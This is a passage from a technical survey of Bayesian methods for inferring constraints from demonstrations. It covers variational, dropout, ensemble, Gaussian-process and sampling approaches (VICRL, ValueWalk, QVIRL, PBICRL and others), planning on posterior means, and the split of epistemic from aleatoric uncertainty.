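If both the posterior and the prior treat the pairs on a finite grid as independent, the exact divergence between them is a sum over all pairs, each counted once. VICRL replaces it with a sum over the pairs in the data, which is easier to compute on small random batches:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\phi\mid\mathcal D)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big] \;\approx \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\phi\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big].$$

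A pair that appears $n$ times in the data now counts $n$ times, and a pair that never appears doesn't count at all.

The repeated counting can stop the distributions from narrowing. A simpler model than VICRL's makes the effect exact. Suppose an observer judges one action safe $n$ times, each time with probability $\phi$, and the prior is flat. The correct posterior is Beta($n+1$, 1), which after 100 judgements has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.01. If the prior term is repeated for every observation, the objective becomes

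$$n\,\Big\{\mathbb E_q[\log\phi] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,\text{Beta}(1,1)\big]\Big\}.$$

The factor $n$ doesn't affect where the maximum lies, so the answer is Beta(2, 1), the correct posterior after a single judgement, whether there are 100 judgements or a million. Its mean is 0.67 and its standard deviation is 0.24.

The same scaling applies to VICRL, since its log-likelihood is also proportional to $N$. Doubling the demonstrations while keeping the same mix of behaviour doubles both terms and leaves the optimum unchanged. An implementation can give the prior term a different weight, but then that weight sets the width of the Betas. The benchmark varied the noise in the environment and the share of demonstrations with violations, but it did not test whether the Betas narrow with more data. Until someone tests this, the width of a Beta from this objective isn't good evidence of how much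 data there is.

The opposite problem affects pairs that appear neither in the demonstrations nor in the policy's own runs. Exact inference with an independent prior would leave an irrelevant pair at its prior probability. Here nothing pulls the pair towards the prior, so its Beta distribution depends on how the network extrapolates. Suppose demonstrations cover speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, over which the network's $u$ rises linearly from 5 to 10 while $v$ stays at 1. If this trend continues, the distribution at 100 m/s is Beta(55, 1), with mean 0.98 and standard deviation 0.02, which is narrower than at any demonstrated speed.

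A third difficulty comes from the likelihood and affects states that the expert visited every time. If every route passes once through the same doorway, lowering the doorway's feasibility reduces every trajectory's weight by the same factor. That factor cancels against $Z(\phi)$, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about whether the feasibility is 0.3 or 0.9. Under exact inference, the Beta posterior at the doorway would equal the prior, however many demonstrations there were. The prior's two parameters therefore matter a great deal, and the paper doesn't state them.

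### Dependence between states

In VICRL, one network outputs the Beta distributions for all states, so similar states tend to get similar means and widths, but each state's value is drawn independently. A sampled constraint can therefore make one point on the floor fully allowed and a point a millimetre away almost fully forbidden, which real obstacles don't do.

Independent Beta distributions understate the uncertainty in a path's total cost when the costs of its steps are correlated. Suppose a path has 100 steps and nothing is known about any of them, so each step's feasibility has a Beta(1, 1) distribution. If the steps are treated as independent, the total cost has mean 50 and a standard deviation of only 2.9, because the errors average out. If the steps all lie in one region and share the same unknown feasibility, the standard deviation is 29.

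The result also depends on how finely the program divides time. A path of 100 steps with mean feasibility 0.99 per step has expected feasibility $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. Splitting each step in two, with the same mean per step, reduces this to 0.13 for the same path. Separate Betas also can't represent a posterior in which one doorway or the other is closed. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* avoids the multiplication by placing its Beta on the whole trajectory, but a separate Beta for each trajectory still doesn't capture how two overlapping trajectories are related.

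### Distributions over network weights

One can instead place the distribution on the network's weights $\omega$, so that the costs of neighbouring states vary together from draw to draw. The divergence from the prior then compares two distributions over weights and enters the objective once, regardless of the number of demonstrations, so the posterior can narrow as data accumulate.

The prior is harder to interpret because people don't have direct beliefs about network weights. Suppose a network marks a state as forbidden when its output is positive, and the prior on the last layer's weights is symmetric around zero. Each state then has a 0.5 prior probability of being forbidden, as under the uniform prior over sets, but the states are no longer independent. Far from the data, the posterior spread comes from this prior and from how the network extrapolates. An analyst can check what the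 prior implies by sampling networks from it before training and counting the forbidden states in each.

*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) applies an approximation that takes little compute to constraints. It uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Ordinary dropout does this only during training. Xu and Liu treat each random pattern of active units as a draw of $\omega$, and use the disagreement between draws to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

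The spread of dropout's predictions far from the data comes from the dropout rate and the architecture. For example, suppose a model has a single unit and outputs $wx$ for input $x$. It drops the unit with probability 0.1 and otherwise scales up the output to keep the average unchanged. The standard deviation of the output is then $|wx|/3$, which grows with distance from $x=0$ regardless of where the data are. If all the demonstrations are at $x=10$, an undemonstrated state at $x=1$ has a tenth of their spread. Dividing the same function equally among 100 independently dropped units reduces the spread everywhere by a factor of ten. More data at $x=10$ would not change either ratio. In a larger network, training discourages spread at the training points, but the spread elsewhere still depends on settings unrelated to the demonstrations.

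An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights, and the disagreement between them serves as the spread. Far from the data, they disagree only because of their starting weights and the randomness of training. On the nine-cell grid, eight constraints explain the path equally well. If each of five networks settled on one of the eight at random, together they would find about four different constraints on average. With a training term that favours small constraints, all five would return {x} and agree that the top row is open. That agreement would come from the shared training term, so it would provide no evidence about the top row.

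Xu and Liu cite several uses of ensembles in ordinary reinforcement learning to measure uncertainty about predictions and values. None of the 18 methods in the summary table of the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues is listed as an ensemble. But the table sorts methods by general framework, so it could easily miss one, and it predates the latest work.

The same table lists no normalizing flow. A normalizing flow draws $z$ from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian and passes it through an invertible function $h$. The result $\omega = h(z)$ can have a complicated distribution whose density is still easy to calculate:

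$$\log q(\omega) = \log q_0(z) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\right| .$$

Here $q_0$ is the density of the simple distribution, and the determinant measures how much $h$ stretches the space around $z$. A flow over a constraint network's weights could in principle give substantial probability to both explanations in the doorway example, where a single Gaussian would tend to cover only one. The prior over weights would still determine the flow's spread in directions that the data don't constrain, and an optimiser could still miss one of the explanations.

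The 2024 method of Xu and Liu uses dropout to obtain a distribution over constraint parameters. Another part of the method, which they call "flow-based", only generates extra trajectories for training. Its network assigns an amount of flow to each action and picks actions in proportion to it.

### Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes don't use neural network weights. In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) fit a Gaussian process to demonstrations from simulated vehicles and a robot arm. They assume that the dynamics and the demonstrator's objective are known, and that each demonstration is locally optimal under the constraints.

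A demonstrator who wants a short path bends it only where the vehicle's dynamics or a constraint requires it. If the dynamics don't require a bend, the demonstrator must be touching the boundary of a forbidden region, and the direction of the bend shows how that boundary is oriented. The method tests each step of each demonstration for such contact. Where it finds contact, it records a constraint value of zero and the direction in which the constraint increases. It discards steps for which more than one direction would fit.

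These records are the data for the Gaussian process. Leaving out the direction data for simplicity, let $K$ hold the prior covariances between the recorded points, $k_s$ the covariances between them and a new state $s$, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, and $y$ the recorded values. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior at $s$ has

$$\text{mean } k_s^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \text{variance } k(s,s) - k_s^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_s .$$

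The variance depends on the locations of the recorded points and the chosen covariance. With one noiseless recorded point and a prior standard deviation of 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.47 at half a length scale from the point, 0.80 at one length scale and 0.99 at two. The spread therefore returns to that of the prior far from the point, and the length scale determines how far. This is easier to predict than the behavior of dropout or an ensemble.

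Only the boundary points count as observations. The other states the demonstrator crossed affect the fit through a penalty that adjusts settings such as the length scale. The posterior can therefore be wide at a state the demonstrator crossed many times if no boundary point is nearby.

In the 2021 experiments, Chou and colleagues compared two ways of classifying states. One used the posterior mean alone, and the other called a state safe only if the mean plus two standard deviations was below zero.

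| Constraint | Wrongly called safe: mean only | With margin | Wrongly called unsafe: mean only | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.004% | 0% | 0.02% | 3.5% |
| Hilly terrain, car | 1.7% | 0.07% | 0.4% | 65% |
| Two boxes, quadrotor | 3.2% | 0.19% | 1.6% | 87% |
| Tree, quadrotor | 0.6% | 0.004% | 0.7% | 31% |
| Robot arm | 1.4% | 0.01% | 0.7% | 71% |

The margin almost eliminated the dangerous mistakes but put much of the map out of bounds, mainly far from the demonstrations. This is unavoidable with a prior mean of zero, because the posterior mean is near zero far from the data and any margin pushes the total above zero. Chou and colleagues consider the caution desirable, since it keeps plans near the data. However, the margin excludes distant states because of the prior, whether or not they are safe.

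The posterior mean has a different weakness. Someone who used it alone could conclude that the middle of an obstacle is safe. In the two-box example, no demonstration could enter an obstacle, so the learned function drifted back towards safe values inside the boxes. On the hilly terrain, the mean misjudged the centres of two forbidden regions.

A neural network trained on the same boundary data did far worse, wrongly labeling 11% to 53% of states as safe, depending on the task. Part of its training encouraged it to label all the demonstrated points as safe, and it extended that label to most of the map. So even with the same data, how undemonstrated states were classified depended heavily on the type of function and how the researchers trained it.

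Gaussian processes also account for correlation between states on a path. If two neighbouring states are each safe with probability 0.9 and their constraint values have correlation 0.95, both are safe with probability 0.88, compared with 0.81 if they were independent. Chou and colleagues' planner calculates this joint probability for the entire path and accepts the path only if the probability meets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, all the plans shown (five for the car and six for the tree) satisfied the true constraint, but these are too few to tell whether 0.9 was accurate.

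Gaussian-process methods for constraints require considerable computation and prior knowledge. Planning for the car took 3 minutes on average, with 70% of that time spent on the Gaussian process and the joint probabilities. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still noted that these methods scale poorly with dataset size and require known dynamics. In reward inference, *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines a Gaussian-process prior with a variational posterior.

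### A belief over box-shaped obstacles

A distribution over whole functions doesn't need a neural network or a Gaussian process if the constraint has a simple shape. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson) uses a belief over box-shaped obstacles, so its uncertainty far from the data comes from the box shape and the prior over box sizes.

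A 2020 study simulated a quadrotor with seven unknown constraint parameters and one demonstration from which to infer them. A planner that used the belief over possible constraints violated the true constraint 0.54 times per task on average. One that sampled possible constraints and tried to satisfy them all averaged 1.30 violations, and one that avoided only the places known to be forbidden averaged 9.10. The researchers drew the true constraints from the belief, so the test shows how useful the belief is when it is right.

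In another of the paper's experiments, the assumed form of the constraint was wrong. A robot arm planned its way around a shelf, which the method represented as one box, and hit a second box that was not in its model. No single box could explain both the collision and the demonstrations, so every candidate had probability zero. The method detected this and switched to a model with two boxes. A flexible neural network could probably have fitted the collision by changing its output near that point, and its user would not have had this sign that the original assumptions were wrong.

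## What carries over from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) infers a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain an expert's behaviour. Sampling constraints is slow because each sample requires solving a planning problem, a step that several later Bayesian IRL methods avoid. A constraint with a finite penalty weight $w$ is a special case of an unknown reward, since the expert maximises $r(s,a) - w z_s$, so the same methods should apply to constraints. The binary indicator $z_s$ and hard constraints, for which $w$ is infinite, complicate this.

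### Walking through reward space

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines a prior over rewards with the Q-value softmax likelihood described earlier. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian prior centred on zero when most states have negligible rewards. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states.

Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of possible reward vectors:

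1. Start from a random vector and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring vector and evaluate the current policy under the new rewards.
3. If a different action would be better in some state, update the policy. This usually takes only a few planning steps, because the new optimal policy resembles the old one.
4. Accept or reject the proposal by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

Starting the planner from the old policy saves computation, but this works less well for constraints, because flipping an indicator changes a state's reward by the whole penalty weight instead of a small step. The old policy is still allowed if the flip lifts a prohibition, but it may have to change in many places if the flip forbids a state on the current best route. Under a hard constraint, the old policy would then have a value of minus infinity, and the planner would need a different starting point.

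Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with a uniform prior, the sampler converges in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states $N$. The proof requires rewards no larger than a constant divided by $N$. They argue that this hardly matters because rescaling all rewards leaves the optimal policy the same, but rescaling also changes how strongly the modelled expert prefers good actions, unless $\beta$ is adjusted to compensate. Under the proof's conditions, the demonstrations can change the relative probability of two reward functions only by a limited factor. With a hard constraint that factor can be infinite, so the guarantee doesn't extend to cases like the two doorways, where a sampler gets stuck.

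### Sampling values instead of rewards

Calculating values from rewards requires planning, but calculating rewards from values takes one step. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore sample the optimal Q-values and recover the reward afterwards:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

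For example, if an action has value 5, the best action in the next state has value 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the action's own reward must be $5 - 9 = -4$. The sampler, ValueWalk, computes the likelihood from the sampled Q-values and the prior from the recovered rewards, with a correction for the change of variables. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the log-posterior to propose distant points that are still probable.

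In the 2024 tests on small grids, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors at very different speeds. The table gives the seconds each method needed per effective sample, a measure that accounts for correlation between samples.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 0.71 |
| 144 | 246 | 18 | 0.77 |

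One cell in the nine-state grid had a reward of −30, and no demonstration entered it, so it resembled a forbidden state. ValueWalk, which used the dynamics, inferred that the cell was bad. AVRIL, the variational method from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did not use the dynamics and rated the cell no worse than most others. A version of AVRIL that did use them corrected this mistake. Avoiding a cell is evidence against it only if the learner can determine from the dynamics that an available action would have led there.

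With a known reward, one could run ValueWalk and subtract the known reward from the rewards it recovers. If the action above has a known reward of −1, the remaining −3 is a penalty. This would work if the penalty can be any positive number, but it fails for forbidden-state indicators because most recovered penalties match no set of forbidden states. With four undecided cells and one shared penalty weight, the permitted reward vectors form 15 rays and one point in a four-dimensional space, and a sampler that moves continuously has zero probability of landing on them.

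An indicator also has no gradient, because it takes only the values 0 and 1. One workaround is to give each cell's penalty a prior with two narrow peaks. If the peaks are at 0 and 10 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the density halfway between them is about 1/130,000 of its value at a peak, so the sampler would rarely move from one peak to the other. Another option is to use gradients for the penalty weight and flip the indicators at random, but each flip requires planning again.

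Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) face a similar problem in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*. They use random changes to search for the most probable reward machine, a small finite-state machine whose rewards depend on past events. Changing one entry at a time was not enough to escape poor solutions, so they change several at once, and fewer as the search proceeds. This might also help a constraint sampler move between alternative doorways, although few random changes to many cells would be useful.

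Hard constraints cause a further difficulty because a forbidden action has a value of minus infinity, and the formula cannot recover a finite reward from that. If the action appears in the demonstrations, the log-likelihood is also minus infinity, so the sampler has no gradient to follow.

The value function also doesn't determine how much of the recovered −4 is reward and how much is cost. If the reward is unknown, −4 could be a reward of −1 with a penalty of 3, or a reward of −4 with no penalty. Even when the reward is known, if the constraint is soft, the subtraction recovers only the cost multiplied by a penalty weight, so doubling every cost and halving the weight gives the same values. These values don't determine the cost limit $\epsilon$ either.

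### Variational posteriors over values

ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on simulated control tasks, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. AVRIL is faster because it learns a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the Q-values. Because the rewards must roughly agree with that one estimate, their distribution is too narrow.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) introduced QVIRL, which fits a distribution over Q-values. For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a list of features. The Q-values form a joint Gaussian in which pairs with similar features have correlated values. The formula above then converts the Q-values into rewards. Its maximum is not Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance. Training balances fitting the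 expert's actions against keeping the distribution over rewards close to its prior.

The main test used 100 random 8-by-8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps, and treated ValueWalk's samples as the reference posterior. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
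| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| True return when planning on the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Average return of a cautious policy over the worst 10% of reference samples | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

QVIRL's intervals contained the true reward about as often as they should. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, so the accuracy of the intervals for the other states depended heavily on a prior of the right form. Here the prior and the true rewards were both Gaussian. The last row suggests that QVIRL is less accurate in the tail of the posterior than near its mean, and a rare but serious prohibition would appear in the tail.

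QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for a strong method without a posterior. These games had no reference posterior, so the results don't show whether QVIRL's intervals remain accurate at that scale.

For constraints, the Gaussian is the main obstacle. Suppose a cell is equally likely to be allowed or to carry a penalty of 10. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance is centred on a penalty of 5 with a standard deviation of 5. It gives a 16% probability to a negative penalty, which would be a bonus for entering, and its density is highest at 5, a penalty the cell can't have. Bajgar and colleagues mention a transformation that would skew QVIRL's distribution, but a skewed distribution with one peak can't represent two separate possibilities.

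QVIRL's treatment of the prior would be useful for inferring constraints. On a finite grid, QVIRL counts every state-action pair once in the divergence, which VICRL does not. In continuous spaces, QVIRL needs a hand-set weight for the prior term and learns only where it has data. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding transitions from places the expert did not visit. A constraint method could do the same, so that its distributions return to the prior there.

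### Rankings that need no planning

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid planning by using a different kind of data. Someone ranks the demonstrations, and the likelihood compares two at a time. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$ as

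$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}} .$$

The denominator contains only the two trajectories being compared, whereas the maximum-entropy likelihood requires planning because its denominator contains every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken.

Bayesian REX first trains a neural network to turn each game screen into 64 features. It then freezes the network and samples only the weights that combine the features into a reward. It sums each demonstration's features only once, so testing a new set of weights takes a few multiplications. With 66 preferences, one for each pair of 12 demonstrations, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one sample.

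Bayesian REX is faster than standard Bayesian IRL, but in the 2020 tests on small grids it did clearly worse when given more than five optimal demonstrations. It did better with ranked demonstrations of mixed quality.

The posterior could also mislead about behaviour unlike the demonstrations. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a mean predicted return of 102.5, against 57.6 for the best trained policy in the comparison, but its true score was 0. The 5th percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, low enough to alert a cautious user. In Breakout, the 5th percentile did not reveal the problem. It was 1.0 for the policy that did nothing, slightly higher than for a weak policy that did score points, and −370 for the best policy. Ranking one run of each policy corrected both predictions.

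A preference likelihood does not use the main evidence for constraints so far, which is that the demonstrator avoided an attractive route. In the three-route example, five trips through B provide no evidence about A unless someone also supplies a trip through A and ranks it lower. The weights are 6 for A and 3 for B, so a person who cared only about reward would prefer the trip through B with probability 1/3. If A is forbidden, the probability is 1. One such ranking therefore favours a constraint on A by 3 to 1.

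### Preference-based constraint inference

Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (PBICRL) applies this idea to constraints. Papadimitriou and Brown introduced it in 2024 in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*. Its indicators $c_j$ and penalty weights $w_j$ belong to features of the environment, such as whether the robot is inside a certain region. The weights are negative here because the model adds them to the known reward:

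$$r(s) = \sum_j \big(w^{\text{known}}_j + c_j w_j\big)\, \phi_j(s),$$

where $\phi_j(s)$ is the value of feature $j$ in state $s$ (elsewhere, $\phi$ stands for feasibility).

The user sorts the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. PBICRL then treats every demonstration in a better group as preferred to every one in a worse group, so the user doesn't have to compare individual pairs.

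The ordinary preference model treats all these comparisons alike. It can't express that hitting a pedestrian is much worse than brushing a branch, while brushing a thick branch is only slightly worse than brushing a thin one. PBICRL adds a margin $m_{k\ell}$ for each pair of groups. If $\tau_i$ is in the better group $k$ and $\tau_j$ in the worse group $\ell$,

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar r(\tau_i) - m_{k\ell}}}{e^{\beta \bar r(\tau_i) - m_{k\ell}} + e^{\beta \bar r(\tau_j)}} ,$$

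where $\bar r(\tau)$ is the average reward per step. With $\beta = 1$ and no margin, a difference of 2 in average reward gives a probability of 0.88. With a margin of 2.9, the difference has to be 4.9 to give the same probability, so a larger margin pushes the inferred rewards of the two groups further apart.

The user states roughly how the gaps compare, for example that the second is four times the first, instead of setting the margins directly. The program tries several sets of margins, infers the constraint for each, and keeps the set whose inferred rewards best match that comparison. The posterior is conditioned on the chosen margins, so it leaves out uncertainty about them.

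The sampler mixes indicator flips with Gaussian weight changes and accepts or rejects each change according to the likelihood ratio. Flipping an indicator requires no gradient or planning, so PBICRL is well suited to binary indicators.

The acceptance rule has no prior term, which amounts to a flat prior, so penalties can drift upwards, as they can in BICRL when the penalty has no upper limit. This happens if every demonstration in the worse groups breaks a rule and none in the best group does, because larger penalties then always raise the likelihood slightly. The size of any finite weights in the output must then depend partly on other settings, such as the starting point or the length of the run.

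In the 2024 simulation of a point moving around two obstacles, PBICRL received three groups of 60 demonstrations. Even without margins, it identified both constraint features. A similar preference method without indicators also penalized features that should have had no penalty. Adding margins brought PBICRL's weights closer to the true ones. In a second experiment, a robot arm had to avoid regions with penalties of 20 and 100.

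Two other tests involved inferring how far forward a simulated robot may run, which also required sampling the position of a boundary. The comparison method, Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL), alternates between training policies and updating a constraint.

| Robot | True boundary | Squared error, ICL | Squared error, PBICRL | Time, ICL | Time, PBICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 8 | 69.7 | 0.07 | 20,650 s | 3,298 s |
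| Ant | 10 | 103.4 | 0.20 | 22,703 s | 3,165 s |

ICL's errors correspond to distances of about 8.4 and 10.2, which fits Papadimitriou and Brown's remark that ICL placed the boundary near the starting position. The comparison favours PBICRL, though, because it received 100 good and 100 bad labelled demonstrations, while ICL received 200 good ones, some of which broke the constraint. PBICRL was also six to seven times faster, somewhat less than the "order of magnitude" that Papadimitriou and Brown claim.

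These results support PBICRL as a way to locate constraints, but its likelihood would make a full posterior overconfident. Three groups of 60 demonstrations produce 10,800 comparisons, which the likelihood treats as independent although each demonstration appears in 120 of them. In the three-route example, ranking five trips through B above five through A produces 25 comparisons, so the likelihood favours a constraint on A by $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion to 1. If the user made a single judgement about the two routes, the evidence is only 3 to 1. PBICRL returns only the most probable values, so this error doesn't show in its output. Getting probabilities from it would require giving the comparisons less weight.

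Averaging the reward over each trajectory also makes a violation count for less in a longer trajectory. One violation with a penalty of 100 lowers the average by 10 in a ten-step trajectory but by only 1 in a hundred-step trajectory. Averaging is therefore a poor way to model a rule the robot must never break.

Preference data avoid one problem with hard constraints. A demonstration that breaks the rule has probability zero under the earlier likelihoods, but the preference likelihood ranks it below any demonstration that obeys. If both demonstrations in a comparison break the rule, the numerator and denominator of the preference probability are both zero, so it is undefined. PBICRL therefore requires finite penalties to distinguish bad demonstrations from very bad ones.

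### Planning on the posterior mean

Once a learner has a posterior over rewards, it has to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the posterior mean reward also has the highest expected return over the whole posterior. For a fixed policy $\pi$ with transition matrix $T^\pi$, the values of all states are

$$V^\pi(R) = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(R)\big] = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[R] .$$

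A policy's value is linear in the reward, so averaging the sampled rewards and then computing the value gives the same answer as averaging the values computed for each sample. The learner can therefore solve one planning problem instead of one for every sample.

The result also holds for constraints with finite penalties, provided that the learner averages the product $w z_s$ of the penalty weight and the constraint indicator. Suppose a state is equally likely to be forbidden with a penalty of 2 or allowed. If it is allowed, the demonstrations provide no evidence about $w$, so its mean stays at the prior value of 50. The correct average penalty is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Multiplying the average weight, 26, by the average indicator, 0.5, would incorrectly give 13.

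For hard constraints, the argument fails. Suppose a robot has to fetch a part from a storeroom with two doors, A and B. The posterior gives probability 0.5 to the forbidden set {A} and 0.5 to {B}. Two plans earn the same reward:

| Plan | Violations if A is forbidden | Violations if B is forbidden | Average violations | Probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In through A, out through A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
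| In through A, out through B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With any finite penalty for each violation, the plans have the same expected return, so the robot can choose either. With a hard constraint, the first plan is legal half the time and the second is never legal. A planner that uses only the posterior mean can't distinguish the plans, because the mean gives each door an indicator of 0.5.

Turning the mean back into a hard constraint doesn't work either. If the planner forbids every door with a positive mean, it forbids both, although one is certainly allowed. If it forbids only doors with a mean above 0.5, it allows both and may choose the plan that is certain to break the rule.

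Linearity fails because meeting a hard constraint depends on whether any violation occurs, while the mean gives only the expected number of violations. If a violation also ends the run, for example because the robot shuts down, the transition matrix depends on the unknown constraint, so the proof no longer applies even to the expected return.

Soft constraints have a related problem. Suppose the robot now passes through only one door per trip, using the forbidden door costs 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. A robot that always uses A has an expected cost of 1 if A is forbidden and 0 if B is, so it meets the limit with probability 0.5. A robot that chooses by coin toss has an expected cost of 0.5 in both cases, so it certainly meets the limit. Under the posterior mean cost, both policies have an expected cost of 0.5, so the mean cost doesn't distinguish them.

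Topper and colleagues did not average their reward machines because it was unclear what an average machine would mean. Sets of forbidden states can be averaged meaningfully, which gives the marginal probability that each state is forbidden. But these probabilities are not a set of forbidden states, so a planner that enforces hard constraints needs the sampled sets themselves.

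## Telling lack of data apart from randomness

A posterior mean of 0.5 for a constraint against using a door can mean that the demonstrations don't show whether people may use it, or that they clearly show that half the people in the building consider it off limits. More data would help only in the first case. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. A forecaster who is certain that the chance of rain is 50% has only aleatoric uncertainty, while one who estimates it at 20% from little data also has epistemic uncertainty about that estimate.

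### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to separate the two kinds starts from entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes with probability $p$, its entropy in bits is $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the answer is certain. Let $y$ be the answer, such as whether a state is forbidden, and let $\omega$ be a candidate model drawn from the posterior. Then

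$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y\mid\mathcal D)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(y;\omega\mid\mathcal D)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_{\omega\mid\mathcal D}\,H\big[p(y\mid\omega)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

The total entropy is the entropy of the candidates' average prediction, and the aleatoric term is the average of their separate entropies. The difference is the mutual information $I$, which is how much one would expect to learn about $y$ by finding out which candidate is right. All the distributions below have mean 0.5 and a total entropy of 1 bit.

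| Predictions of the candidate models | Epistemic (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 0.01, half 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spread as Beta(1, 1) | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Spread as Beta(50, 50) | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If every model gives a probability of 0.5, knowing which one is right wouldn't help predict the answer. If half give 0.01 and half give 0.99, each model is nearly certain, and almost all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement.

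Each BICRL sample is a set of forbidden states, so it gives every state a 0 or a 1, and the aleatoric term is always zero. For cell b of the nine-cell grid, all of the entropy is therefore epistemic, both the 1 bit with the uniform prior and the 0.47 bits with a prior probability of 0.1.

The row for Beta(1, 1) looks wrong because 72% of the entropy counts as irreducible, even though this flat distribution normally represents complete ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) use this case against the decomposition in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They accept the equation but argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Mutual information is highest when half the hypotheses give the outcome a probability of 0 and half give it a probability of 1, but a learner in that state at least knows that the outcome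 isn't random.

This criticism is much weaker for hard constraints. A cell is either forbidden or allowed, so an even split between 0 and 1 is the right way to represent ignorance, and the misleading 0.72 comes from using a Beta distribution for a quantity that has only two possible values. The criticism applies fully if feasibility is the share of people who consider something safe. The true share could then be 0 or 1, in which case none of the uncertainty would be irreducible. Wimmer and colleagues also show that the epistemic part changes when a distribution shifts without changing width. It is 0.04 bits for a uniform distribution between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one between 0.45 and 0.85.

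### Sources of randomness

In constraint inference, "aleatoric" can refer to several kinds of randomness, most of which are not uncertainty about the constraint.

Randomness most often means random transitions. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible randomness of the environment, which makes some states and actions inherently risky. A robot that knows exactly which cells are forbidden can still slip into one. This randomness matters for planning and for the demonstrator likelihood, but the rule itself is still definite. Likewise, with a soft constraint, chance affects whether a policy stays within the cost limit, but not what the costs and the limit are.

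The likelihood also models demonstrator error. This error makes each demonstration weaker evidence, but the resulting uncertainty about the constraint is epistemic. In the three-route example with a prior of 0.1, the probability that C is forbidden rises from 0.31 after five trips through B to 0.97 after twenty. The posterior's entropy falls from 0.89 bits to 0.19, although the assumed level of demonstrator error stays the same.

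Demonstrators may also obey different rules. Suppose delivery drivers may use a certain lane and other drivers may not, and 30% of the recordings come from delivery drivers. If the recordings don't identify them, the best a model can do is treat the lane as open to a random driver with probability 0.3. This leaves 0.88 bits of entropy, no matter how many recordings there are. Adding the type of vehicle to the data removes this entropy, because each driver's rule is definite and the randomness comes from missing information in the records. A robot driving there needs information about which group's rule applies to it, which a person could supply directly.

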